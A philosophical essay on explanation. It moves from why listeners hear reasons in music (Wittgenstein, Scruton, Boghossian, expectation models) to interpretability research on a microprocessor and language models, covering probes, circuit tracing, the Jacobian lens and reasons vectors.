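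Which patterns count as a tune depends on the listener. If each note of "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" lasted an hour, the ratios between the notes would be the same, but nobody would hear the tune. In the 1980s Stewart Hulse and colleagues trained starlings to tell rising patterns of tones from falling ones. The birds mostly failed when the experimenters moved the patterns into an unfamiliar range, though to a person the patterns would have sounded much the same. An explanation of why we hear two performances as the same tune therefore has to include facts about human listeners as well as the sounds.

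### Reasons that a listener accepts

None of this explains to a musician why the tune is better with one note than with another, or why a passage seems to go wrong. Wittgenstein discussed such questions with a few students in Cambridge in 1938. In their notes, the *Lectures on Aesthetics*, he remarks that people who know about music seldom call it beautiful. They say "Look at this transition", or that a passage is incoherent, and use words closer to "right" and "correct". Similarly, a customer who knows about suits tells the tailor that a sleeve is too long, or just has it altered.

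Wittgenstein's own example is the eighteenth-century poet Klopstock, who had mildly bored him. Klopstock printed the metre above his poems, and when Wittgenstein tried stressing it abnormally hard, he found the poems splendid and thought he saw why Klopstock had printed it. Without learning anything new about his nervous system, he had found a way of reading that made sense of the lines, and he could pass it on by reading them aloud.

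According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein's Aesthetics*, Wittgenstein denied that psychological experiments can answer questions such as why certain bars make a peculiar impression. He thought that statistics about other people's reactions were irrelevant, and that a comparison helps, for instance with another theme or with a slightly altered version of the same bars. He didn't deny that listeners sometimes discover something specific, such as that they had wanted a minor ninth and not a minor seventh, but he didn't think such discoveries explained why the whole piece satisfies them.

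Schroeder (2017), in *‘Too ridiculous for words’*, defends this view with an example from Thomas De Quincey, who had wondered since boyhood why the knocking at the gate after the murder in *Macbeth* filled him with awe. The answer that eventually satisfied him was that the murder had cut the killers off from ordinary human life, and we feel how completely that life had stopped only when the knocking starts it again. Schroeder contrasts this with finding out why a certain food gives you a headache. A doctor would look for a hidden ingredient and a general law, and could show you that your own guess was wrong. De Quincey already knew everything that happens in the scene and wanted a description that made his reaction seem reasonable. On Schroeder's reading of Wittgenstein, the correct explanation is the one that satisfies De Quincey.

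This treats as one two questions that De Quincey might have wanted answered: what there is in the scene to be awed by, and what in fact produced his awe. He could be wrong about the second, as Davidson's poisoner could be wrong about his motive. Perhaps any sudden loud noise at that point would have had the same effect on him, which a director could test by substituting a thunderclap. Schroeder partly allows for this. In another of Wittgenstein's examples, a man feels uneasy about the front of a building and then sees that the door is too low. Schroeder says that even if the unease really came from some forgotten memory, the door is still too low. That seems right, but then the man's acceptance of the explanation settles only how the building now strikes him, not what caused his unease.

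### Sounds and tones

The English philosopher and amateur composer Roger Scruton based his theory of music on the difference between these two kinds of explanation. In *The Aesthetics of Music* (1997), he distinguishes sounds, which are events in the physical world, from *tones*, which are what we hear when we hear sounds as music. He defines a tone as a sound "which exists within a musical ‘field of force’" (quoted in Buhler 1999, *Review of Roger Scruton, The Aesthetics of Music*).

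In "Baa, Baa, Black Sheep" the melody leaps up at "black" and climbs further before it settles, but nothing physically moves upward. The air at the listener's ear only vibrates faster. Scruton imagines someone who groups the notes correctly and hears that they start on C and come to rest on G, but hears no upward movement. He thinks this person has perceived the notes as a unit but not as music. "Up" is therefore a metaphor that we cannot replace with a literal term, because without it we would no longer be describing what we hear.

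Scruton compares hearing movement in music to seeing a face in a picture. You see the canvas, which you believe is in front of you, and at the same time you see a face in it, which you don't believe is there, without confusing the two. Scruton calls this *double intentionality*, meaning that one experience has two objects. In music, the two objects are the sounds, which you believe are occurring, and the movement you imagine in them.

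Tones also seem to act on one another. When a melody passes from the oboe to the violins without a break, the first violin note sounds like a consequence of the last oboe note, though the oboe did nothing to the violins. Scruton calls this *virtual causality*. Sometimes it sounds physical, as if one note had pushed the next. More often, he thinks, it sounds like somebody acting. One note makes the next the right or fitting response, and he calls this an order of intention, "in which one thing serves as the reason for another".

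Musical qualities, unlike colours, can respond to reasons. Bees see colours that we cannot, and no discussion would teach us to see them. But Scruton points out that you can give someone reasons to hear the drumbeats that open Beethoven's Violin Concerto as part of the melody or as a long upbeat to it, and the listener can then choose. This works only within limits, since no argument would get anyone to hear the drumbeats as a waltz.

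Scruton thinks that the sounds and the music are the same events. He compares his view with that of the seventeenth-century philosopher Spinoza, who held that mind and body are one reality that we can conceive as either mental or physical. Each conception is complete in its own terms, and we can't use one to explain or predict the other. Scruton later called his own version *cognitive dualism*. *Making an Anthropological Case* (2015) contrasts this dualism of ways of understanding with ontological dualism, which holds that there are two kinds of thing. The paper also quotes his main example outside music, the human face, which we can see as a piece of anatomy or as somebody looking at us.

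In *The Soul of the World* (2014) Scruton applied the idea much more widely. In a passage that Poss quotes in *Scruton on nothing buttery*, he objected to saying that a person is nothing but an animal, or that Beethoven's Ninth Symphony is nothing but a sequence of pitched sounds. He hoped that philosophers who stopped talking this way about symphonies would stop talking this way about the world as a whole, and he called this the first step in the search for God. A reader can accept his point about symphonies without extending it to the world as a whole or joining that search.

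Davidson's anomalous monism is similar to Scruton's view, since on both views one event can have two descriptions that no strict law connects. But Davidson used his to explain how wanting the light on can make a finger move. If neither description can help to explain or predict what falls under the other, as Scruton says, it is hard to see how anyone could even say that the desire makes the finger move.

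### One cadence, two descriptions

The contrast is easier to judge in the last two chords of an ordinary hymn, a *dominant seventh* on G followed by a chord of C, the home chord, or *tonic*.

| Voice | First chord (Hz) | Second chord (Hz) | What a musician hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | B, 246.9 | C, 261.6 | The leading note rises to the home note |
| Second | G, 196.0 | G, 196.0 | A note held in common |
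| Third | F, 174.6 | E, 164.8 | The dissonant seventh falls and resolves |
| Bass | G, 98.0 | C, 130.8 | The bass arrives home |

In physical terms, two of the voices have changed frequency by about 6%, one has not changed, and the bass has risen in frequency by about 33%. The notes of the second chord are close to the fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth harmonics of a tone at 32.7 hertz, so they blend well. The notes of the first chord are near the fourth, seventh, eighth and tenth harmonics of a tone at 24.5 hertz, but the F is nearly 2% too high, so the second chord fits a single harmonic series a little better.

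A musician asked why the second chord is there will say that the B and the F left something unfinished, and that the C and the E finish it. This answer has the structure of a reason. If an A minor chord comes instead, with A in the bass, listeners hear an evasion and expect the composer to try again. The A minor chord sounds smooth in itself, but it is the wrong resolution of the chord before it, or a deliberate delay of the right one.

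The acoustics of the two chords alone can't account for this. Many blues songs end on a dominant seventh chord, and listeners who know the style don't wait for it to resolve, though they would if they heard the same frequencies in a hymn. Wittgenstein suggests one reason in the *Lectures on Aesthetics*, where he says that the rules of harmony express how certain people wanted chords to follow one another. A physical explanation would have to include the listener's brain and how years of hearing hymns or blues had changed it.

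Scruton goes too far, though, in claiming that the two descriptions are sealed off from each other. If an engineer lowers the E in the last chord from 164.8 to 155.6 hertz, the chord becomes minor, and she can predict from this change in the sound that most Western listeners will hear the music as darker. She can do so only because she or someone else has already heard minor chords, and Unwin's synthesizer has the same limit. So Scruton may be right that nobody could work out the musical description from the frequencies alone, but the frequencies could still help to explain it.

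He also concedes too much to physics when he says that the concept of music explains nothing that "organised sound" would not explain equally well. The congregation hesitated at the A minor chord because it was not the tonic they were waiting for, and for the same reason they would have hesitated in any other key or with any other organ. A physicist could list all the combinations of frequencies that would have had this effect, but to work out which ones belonged on the list, she would need to know which chord was the tonic.

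### Does the fit have an explanation?

If we can hear a passage as tragic or grateful, something about the notes may make it right to hear it that way. Scruton thought nothing could explain why it is right, because explaining a metaphor would turn it into a literal truth and make it lose its point. Boghossian (2002), in *On Hearing the Music in the Sound*, agrees that no sound literally rises or gives thanks, but rejects Scruton's conclusion.

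Boghossian doubts that listeners are using metaphors at all. Someone who calls evening a piece of porcelain knows that it isn't one, whereas most listeners have never noticed that melodies don't literally rise. He also thinks the face in the picture isn't quite the right model. If you see a platypus in the well-known drawing that most people see as a duck or a rabbit, you have done nothing wrong, but he says that someone who heard callous cynicism in the slow movement of Beethoven's *Eroica* symphony would be hearing it incorrectly. Scruton also talks of hearing music correctly or incorrectly, but Boghossian thinks Scruton's theory can't explain what makes one hearing more correct than another.

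As evidence that the fit has an explanation, Boghossian cites 23 passages that the musicologist Deryck Cooke collected in 1959. In each, a major scale rising from the first note to the fifth expresses an outgoing joy. One of Scruton's two replies was that an effect depends on its whole context. A theme in Wagner's *Die Walküre* sounds tense and tragic partly because of its *suspensions*, notes held over from one chord so that they clash with the next. If you take them out and change the ending and a little of the rhythm, you get something like the serene opening of Mendelssohn's Scottish Symphony, but nobody could have known in advance that the result would be serene rather than insipid. Boghossian answers that an explanation only has to pick out features that would together have a similar effect in another piece, even if nobody could have predicted that effect.

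Scruton's other reply was that Cooke's rules are merely habits of taste. As Boghossian points out, this concedes that the rising scale does have a constant meaning across different works, which the appeal to context denied. But Cooke's list is weaker evidence than Boghossian allows. Cooke was looking for passages that fitted, and 23 successes say little unless we know how many rising major scales express nothing of the kind. (Plenty of finger exercises begin with one.)

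Boghossian also sees a difficulty for the rival theory that music expresses an emotion by resembling it. The philosopher Malcolm Budd says that the move from a dissonance to its resolution resembles the move from tension to release, but the "tension" in a chord was one of the things we wanted to explain. The theory would have to explain it in terms of features such as intervals and speed, which we can describe without words like "tension". Boghossian claims only that Scruton never showed this to be impossible.

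Other critics think Scruton separates tones from too much else. Buhler accepts that we hear tone in sound when we hear music, but says the division between them "is not so innocent". Listening in that way depends on a culture with concert halls and people who have the leisure to sit in them, and Scruton doesn't ask who pays for that culture. Scruton himself says that musical experience occurs only within a musical culture, so the objection doesn't refute him, but it raises the question of whose standards he is using when he calls one chord the right response to another. On his account, those standards come from tonality, the Western system of keys and home chords. Buhler suggests that some composers abandoned tonality because they distrusted the image of social harmony it offered.

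*Making an Anthropological Case* argues that understanding music also involves understanding how the sound is physically made. It cites the composer Simon Waters's example of going from middle C to the C above. This takes almost no effort on a piano but is very difficult on a bassoon, and on a cello the hand has to move a considerable distance along the string. A listener who hears strain in the bassoon hears something about how the sound was made. Scruton's listener would miss this, because he attends to the tones regardless of how anyone produced them.

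### Predicting the next note

Scruton assumed that science could explain little about hearing one note as the reason for another, but Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, thought it should explain a great deal. In *Music, Mind, and Meaning* (1981), Minsky complains that theorists describe the patterns in music but not the processes in people who listen to it, and he asks for a deeper, causal explanation.

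Minsky's main example is the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony, three short notes followed by a longer, lower one. He says that at first you can hear them either as the fifth and third notes of a minor key or as the third and first notes of a major one, but that once you know the symphony, the major hearing is unthinkable. He suggests that minds contain many simple processes, which he calls agents. When one agent recognises the first half of the theme, it sends a message that makes a second agent more sensitive, so that it can recognise the second half from weaker cues. On his account, this is what expecting the second half consists of. If the second half doesn't come, the second agent registers that something is missing. None of these agents needs to understand music or be able to reproduce the tune.

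Minsky offers no experiments, and he doubted that simple statistics could explain how we follow complex music. But statistical models have since become the main way of testing ideas about musical expectation. A program learns from a large collection of music how often each note or chord follows various others. It then gives every possible continuation a probability *p*, and measures the surprise of what actually comes as

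surprise = −log₂ *p*

If the program gives the C chord at the end of our hymn a probability of 0.8, the chord's surprise is about 0.3 bits. If it gives the A minor chord 0.05, that chord's surprise is about 4.3 bits. A second quantity, *uncertainty*, measures how evenly the program spreads probability across the possible chords before the next one is played.

Vincent Cheung and colleagues used such a model in "Uncertainty and Surprise Jointly Predict Musical Pleasure" (2019). They calculated the surprise and uncertainty of about 80,000 chords from 745 American pop hits, then had 39 people listen to chord sequences from some of the songs, without lyrics or melody, and rate their pleasure. People liked a chord when they had been fairly sure what was coming and it surprised them, or when they had been unsure and it didn't surprise them.

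In 2022 Pius Kern and colleagues recorded magnetic brain activity in 35 people listening to Western classical music, and compared how well different models of each note's surprise predicted that activity. Models that had learned from a large body of music, including a neural network of the type used in language models, did better than a model based on simple Gestalt-like rules, such as a preference for small steps between notes. The brain's response mostly reflected fewer than ten preceding notes.

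These results support Minsky's general approach. They also undermine the idea that the pull from one chord to the next can't be explained causally, because they begin to identify what in a listener produces the pull and what kind of experience it comes from. A person who grew up with the blues should assign different probabilities to the chord after a dominant seventh, and should hear it differently.

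Whether the models also explain the reasons heard in music is less clear. On Scruton's own account there is a good argument that they might. When we have explained how paint and eyesight make us see a face in a canvas, no actual face remains for us to explain. In the same way, if the B in our cadence doesn't really call for a C, and we only imagine that it does, then to explain the imagining may be to explain everything. (Beethoven's own reasons for writing a chord are another matter. Those were real, and they raise the questions about action that Davidson discussed.)

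How expected a note is doesn't determine whether it is right. A cadence that everyone expects can still be a dull choice. A careless pianist's wrong note and a bold stroke by Haydn can have the same probability, and so be equally surprising, but the first is a mistake and the second may be the best moment in the piece. Often we hear the difference only later, when the music that follows makes sense of the stroke. A model with a longer memory might capture this, but the brain responses that Kern's group measured depended on too few notes to do so.

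A better model might learn to predict which surprises experienced listeners come to accept, which would show what they approve of. It could probably also predict which listeners a critic will persuade to hear Beethoven's drumbeats as part of the melody. But a listener who is still deciding how to hear the drumbeats can't use a prediction of her decision as a reason for it. She will want to know something about the music, such as that the orchestra soon takes up the same rhythm, and then she will listen again.

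## Looking inside a microchip and a language model

Psychologists who study how people hear music can record only a small part of a listener's brain activity, and they can't rerun it with one neuron changed. Researchers can record everything that happens in a computer chip or a language model and rerun it as often as they like. If complete knowledge of the substrate were enough to explain what a system does, it should be enough to explain what a chip or a language model does.

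### Three games on one chip

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the methods of neuroscience on a machine that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502. This processor was used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in Atari's games console. Another team had removed a chip's casing, photographed the silicon and worked out how its 3,510 transistors (tiny electrical switches) connect. That team then wrote a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second. Jonas and Kording used it to run the start-up of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

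Neuroscientists often learn what a part of the brain does by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording did the same with the transistors, disabling them one at a time and checking whether each game still started. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two of the games. No transistor is specifically for *Donkey Kong*, though someone who found the same pattern in a brain might claim to have discovered *Donkey Kong* cells. Each transistor belongs to a circuit that does something simple, such as adding two binary digits, and a particular game may or may not need that circuit to start.

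If a chip with a lesioned transistor can't start *Pitfall* and an intact chip can, the lesion explains the difference, but it doesn't explain how the intact chip runs the game.

The recordings were no more helpful. Jonas and Kording treated each switch from off to on like the firing of a neuron. A few transistors fired at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, although none of the five they show has any direct role in setting it. Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves, but these were by-products of the computation. They also used a statistical test to find which regions influence others. It correctly showed that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, where the chip collects results, but for *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. When they compressed the activity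 of all the transistors into six patterns, two followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. These signals are real, but they don't explain what the chip does with what it reads.

Students of electrical engineering learn a different explanation. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and turns on the parts that carry it out, such as the adder, which adds the numbers in two registers. The adder consists of logic gates, and each gate consists of a few transistors. None of the methods recovered this hierarchy.

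Jonas and Kording suggest several reasons. Each game uses many of the chip's functions at once, so lesions would have been more informative on a chip that repeated a single arithmetical operation. The method that compressed the activity could find only simple, linear patterns. There is also no general method for working out what a circuit does from its wiring diagram. They add that someone who understood binary numbers well might look for an adder and find one. People normally read circuits this way, which involves deciding what the voltages stand for. If a high voltage counts as 1, for example, a certain gate outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, but if a low voltage counts as 1, the same gate outputs 1 when either input is 1. The transistors behave identically under both conventions, so calling it an "and" gate assumes that a high voltage stands for 1.

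The study shows that certain methods failed, which is weaker than showing that the substrate can't explain the chip. The simulator predicts every state using only the wiring and the behaviour of the transistors. But as with Putnam's peg, a calculation can give the right result without helping someone understand why it happens. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too quickly from chips to brains, which are much noisier and have hundreds of types of cell.

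### Probes and the Othello board

Engineers can look up the 6502's design, but researchers have to work out what a language model's activations stand for, because training sets the weights and no engineer decides what each activation will represent. The simplest tool is a *probe*, a small program that learns to predict some fact about the input from a model's activations alone. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, give the example of a probe for truth. Its trainers feed a model sentences such as "China is bigger than the Vatican" and "Russia is smaller than Hungary". For each sentence, they give the probe the activations from one layer (one stage of the calculation) and the label "true" or "false", but not the sentence itself. If the probe then sorts new sentences correctly, its trainers infer that the layer represents truth.

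That inference is risky. One early probe of this kind was trained on affirmative sentences and failed on sentences containing "not", so it had not learned to detect truth in general. Even a probe that works shows only that the information is present. The brightness of the last pixel could also be read from some of the 6502's transistors that had no direct part in setting it.

The best-known early case involves the board game Othello, in which players take turns to place black and white discs. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network, of the same type as a language model, to continue lists of moves, without ever showing it a board. Using probes, they could still tell from its activations which squares held which discs. They needed flexible probes, because simple ones, which only add up activations with fixed weights, did poorly when the labels were "black" and "white". In 2023 Neel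 Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes worked well if the labels were "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means the colour of the player who moves next.

The labels matter because a simple probe can only form weighted sums. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. Then the disc is black when *m* × *t* = 1 and white when *m* × *t* = −1. No weighted sum of *m* and *t* separates these two cases, so a simple probe can't use them to tell whether a disc is black or white, even though a network that tracks both has all the information needed.

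Friedman and Duede take the case to show how easily researchers project their own concepts onto a model. A human spectator thinks of the board as black and white, and a researcher who had tried only those labels might have concluded that the network had no simple representation of the board. One can also read the episode more hopefully, since trying different labels taught researchers something about the network. It chooses moves for both sides in turn, so whether a disc belongs to the player about to move matters more than the disc's colour.

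### Tracing a circuit

A probe finds only what its trainers have labelled. To find features without choosing them in advance, researchers train a second network to reproduce a model's activations by combining features from a very long list, using only a few at a time. They need the second network because most neurons in a language model are active in many unrelated contexts. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a list of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They labelled a feature by reading passages in which it was active.

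They then traced how features affect one another on a given input, a method they call *circuit tracing*. One input was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which the model completed with "Austin". The tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for saying a capital to produce "Austin". A more direct path from Dallas to Austin was also active.

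Lindsey and colleagues did the tracing on a simplified copy of the model, so its results are only hypotheses about the original. After fixing their labels for the features, they tested these hypotheses by intervening on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

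These are much better experiments than removing a transistor, which shows only that the game needs it. When researchers swap Texas for California and the model answers Sacramento, they learn what the swapped part contributes, because that answer would be right if Dallas were in California. But the examples are selected. Lindsey and colleagues say that their tracing gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the inputs they tried, and that even then it captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. The simplified copy also reuses the original's *attention patterns*, which determine how information moves from one word to another, but doesn't explain them.

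### Planning a rhyme

A language model can consider possible rhymes for a line before it starts writing the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Tracing back from "rabbit", they found that much of the computation behind the word had happened at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate endings, "rabbit" and "habit". The researchers had expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to improvise a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

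To check whether these features mattered, the researchers suppressed the features for both candidate words and added one for "green", which they had found in another poem. They repeated this at different positions in the text and measured how likely the model was to end the line with a different word. The intervention affected the ending only when they made it at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the features they had identified may not have included those for the planned words.

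A later experiment by Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, shows that a planned word can also shape the words before it. Given a first line ending in "night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the researchers could detect "fight" at the start of that line. When they replaced it with "light", the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

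### Words a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues detected "fight" with a new method, the *Jacobian lens*. At each layer the model holds a long list of activations, *h*. A slight change in *h* slightly changes the activations in the final layer, *h*_final, and so the scores that the model gives to possible words. The method measures these rates of change and averages them over many positions in a thousand texts:

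*J* = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*

Multiplying *h* by *J* and then applying the model's last step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. High scores go to words that those activations tend to make the model output, now or later. The averaging is meant to find what the model is ready to output in many contexts, not just what it will output next in this one.

Researchers can also use the lens to swap one word for another while leaving the remaining activations unchanged. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". "Spider" appeared in the lens but in neither the input nor the output. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped it for "ant", the answer became "6". They tested 50 questions of this kind, with replacements chosen at random from the same category. After the swap, the answer that fit the new word became the model's first choice 70% of the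 time for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

Exchanging the animals took effect earlier in the model than exchanging the numbers directly, by about 17% of the model's depth. This suggests that the model identifies the animal first and then works out the number. If "spider" had worked only because its pattern already contained some of the pattern for "8", both exchanges should have taken effect at the same depth.

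The same replacement can also change the answers to different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, language and continent to the correct ones for China. Across countries, months, animals and numbers, such replacements succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. Countries did best and number words worst. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or the lens represents them badly. The lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary.

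One experiment used passages in Spanish and other languages. The name of the language appeared in the lens about equally often whatever the task. When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's representation of "Spanish" with that of "French", the model said that the Spanish passage was in French. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. So a representation can be present in the same form during two tasks and affect only one of them, and a probe that only detected "Spanish" would not show this.

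According to Anthropic's summary of the work, a model that can't use these representations still talks normally and recalls simple facts, but loses its higher-order abilities. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with the theory that human brains have a *global workspace*, a limited store of information available for speech and reasoning, while most processing happens outside it. They take no position on whether the model feels anything.

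Nearly all of these results come from the company that makes the models, though outsiders have begun to examine them. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) describe exchanges with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey during which the report changed, partly in response to their questions. *J-Space*, an explainer from Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, reproduces a small example on an open model.

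Some of the representations have more to do with motives than the representation of spiders does. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues investigated why language models sometimes appear to react emotionally, and found representations of emotion concepts in Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026). Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in the lens. Removing those representations largely undid the improvement.

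Byrne and Hilbert warn against confusing representing redness with being red, and the same distinction applies to language models. A model must represent fear to write a frightened character, but it can do so without being afraid. Likewise, a model can represent "honest" without valuing honesty, although in this case its better behaviour did depend on the representation.

### What the activations are about

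At the line break in the carrot poem, the model's state is a list of numbers. Anyone with the weights could use that list to calculate how likely each possible next word is, without knowing that the text is a poem. That calculation would be a substrate explanation. "This feature represents the word 'rabbit'" is a different kind of statement, because it describes what some of the numbers are about.

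In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers use "feature" both for a pattern inside the model and for what the pattern stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the pattern the *vehicle* of a representation and what it stands for its *content*. The vehicle can have a size and a position in the network, and it has causes and effects that we make sense of through the content. Unlike the vehicle, the content can be mistaken. If the model's Texas features were active in a sentence about Denver, no law of physics would be broken, but the model would have represented something incorrectly.

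Philosophers disagree about whether a vehicle gets its content from the inputs that activate it, the outputs it leads to, its relations to other vehicles or its history in training. Interventions help narrow the options. The "green" feature was active on the word "green" in many contexts, including misspellings, so it doesn't stand for an exact sequence of letters. Adding the feature made a line more likely to end differently, so it also affects what the model writes.

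Someone could have calculated that putting in the pattern for "ant" would produce "6" without knowing what an ant is, and the same is true of any single run. A defender of substrate explanation could therefore say that content is only a convenient label. But across the exchanges of animals and countries, the new answer tends to be true of whatever the researchers put in, and it is hard to see how to state that regularity without mentioning what the patterns stand for. The regularity is far from perfect, with success rates between about 40% and 70%, so it resembles one of Dennett's noisier bar patterns.

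It is less clear how many features a model has. When researchers allow more items in their list, one feature may split into several narrower ones. Some researchers take this as a sign that they haven't yet found the true set. Williams and colleagues doubt that a true set exists. They think researchers should judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does.

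In 2025, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi proposed a stricter standard, with four conditions for the explanations this field should seek. An explanation should be about the network itself and not the larger product around it, refer to things that really exist in the network, trace the causal steps from input to output, and be falsifiable. A probe on its own fails the third condition because it finds only a correlation. The account of the carrot poem does fairly well, because it specifies a place and a step, and the experiment with "green" could have refuted it. The second condition is harder to apply if the list of features depends partly on researchers' choices. It may be enough that the features are real in Dennett's sense, as patterns that support good predictions.

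None of the four conditions mentions reasons, and a representation needn't be a reason for anything. The bent metal strip in an old thermostat arguably represents the temperature of the room, but few people would say that the thermostat has a reason to turn on the heating. The Dallas case comes closer to involving a reason, because the fact that Dallas is in Texas supports the answer "Austin", and the answer changed as it should when the researchers changed the state. So the model's answer depends on something that supports it. The experiment doesn't settle whether the model treats it as support, or what that would amount to.

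### Whole thoughts

A person's reason usually combines a complete thought, such as that the plane goes to London, with an attitude to it, whereas "Texas" and "rabbit" are single concepts. David Chalmers argued in 2025 that researchers should aim at *propositional interpretability*, which means describing a system by its attitudes to propositions, such as what it believes and what it is trying to bring about. One of his goals is a log of these attitudes as they arise. It would have to show that a model represents Paris as the capital of France, not merely that "Paris", "France" and "capital" are all active. It would also have to distinguish between attitudes with the same content, such as believing that the house is on fire and intending to set it on fire. Chalmers says that nobody yet has broad and reliable techniques for this.

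Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, offer a first step, which treats the neurons themselves as reasons. They mean reasons for belief, in the way that black clouds are a reason to expect rain. Their method works as follows:

1. Choose a set of situations, such as pictures of handwritten digits with their correct labels.
2. Identify a proposition with the situations in which it is true. "This is a 3" is then the set of pictures labelled 3.
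3. Run the network on every picture and list the activations of one neuron. This list is the neuron's *reasons vector*.
4. Start with a probability for each picture, multiply it by e raised to the neuron's activation on that picture, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Compare the odds of the proposition before and after. The neuron's strength as a reason for it is half the natural logarithm of the new odds divided by the old.

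Suppose there are only four pictures, and a neuron has an activation of 2 on both of the 3s and 0 on the others.

| Picture | Activation | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| Another 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
| A 5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| An 8 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.06 |

The odds that the picture is a 3 rise from 1 to about 7.4, and half the logarithm of 7.4 is 1, so the neuron supports "this is a 3" with strength 1. In one of Hornischer and Leitgeb's own examples, the strength is 2.36, which multiplies the odds by about 112. One neuron can support several propositions and count against others, so the method suits neurons that are active in unrelated contexts. One interprets a group of neurons by adding up their vectors.

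They tested the method with 1,024 pictures on a small network that reads digits with over 99% accuracy. Neurons in the early layers gave weak reasons and those in later layers stronger ones. They then pushed some of 20 neurons in a late layer to change the network's answers. For nine of the ten digits, pushing the neurons that counted most strongly against the digit always stopped the network from recognising it. This isn't very impressive, since a large disturbance may well spoil the right answer whatever the neurons mean. It is harder to make the network report a particular digit that isn't there. For seven of the ten digits, pushing the neurons that most strongly supported the digit did so in about 60% of cases.

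The researchers also trained a network to have stronger reasons for its answers and compared it with one trained in the usual way. The two were equally accurate on ordinary pictures. When the researchers added noise designed to fool the networks, the first got 44.6% right and the second 27.1% at the higher of two reported noise levels.

For language, Hornischer and Leitgeb used a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, and excerpts from film reviews. The model had to classify each review as "a) positive" or "b) negative". Changing a handful of activations in its last layer flipped a correct "positive" to "negative" in 97.9% of cases, and a correct "negative" to "positive" in 98.6%. However, the last layer determines the model's next word, so the activations there may have more to do with producing the letter "a" than with whether the reviewer liked the film. The flips would look the same either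 way. Hornischer and Leitgeb say that the method still needs testing on bigger models and harder tasks.

These reasons may belong to an observer rather than to the network. Black clouds are a reason for someone who sees them to expect rain. In the same way, a neuron's activation is a reason for anyone who knows about it to believe that the picture is a 3. It is a reason for the network only if the network uses it that way, so the interventions matter more to this claim than the strengths do. The results also depend on which situations are included. If the set contains no badly written 7 that looks like a 1, then "the writer meant a 7" and "this looks like a 7" are true of exactly the same pictures, and the method can't determine which of them a neuron supports. Hornischer and Leitgeb suggest that one could include such cases, but that requires someone to think of them.

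### Belief, acceptance and second choices

Friedman and Duede raise a similar difficulty for probes. A probe that correctly sorts sentences into true and false may be responding to truth, to what most experts believe, or to what sounds reasonable. All three would give the same labels for most sentences anyone would put in a training set.

Friedman and Duede's main objection is about the attitude. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose that a representation in a language model is like a belief to the extent that it meets four conditions. It should usually be accurate, cohere with the model's other representations, work the same way across different subjects, and guide what the model does. Friedman and Duede reply that much of this is also true of *acceptance*, which is treating something as settled for a practical purpose, whether or not one believes it. A builder working out a budget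 may accept that it will rain all month. Her plans depend on this and are consistent with it, but she wouldn't bet on it.

Acceptance changes with the stakes. If the builder would now lose her contract in a dry month, she may plan for sunshine instead, though she has learned nothing new about the weather. A belief should change only when the evidence does. We can therefore find out which attitude someone has by varying the stakes and the evidence separately. A probe trained only to match activations with the label "true" can't make this distinction, because its training examples varied neither the stakes nor the evidence.

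The objection holds only against probes as researchers now use them. Researchers could run a probe on conversations in which the stakes rise but the evidence stays the same, and check whether its reading changes. Friedman and Duede accept that someone might design the right examples, but call this a research task in itself. Designing them would also require knowing which differences in a conversation count as differences in stakes for a language model, and the activations don't include that information.

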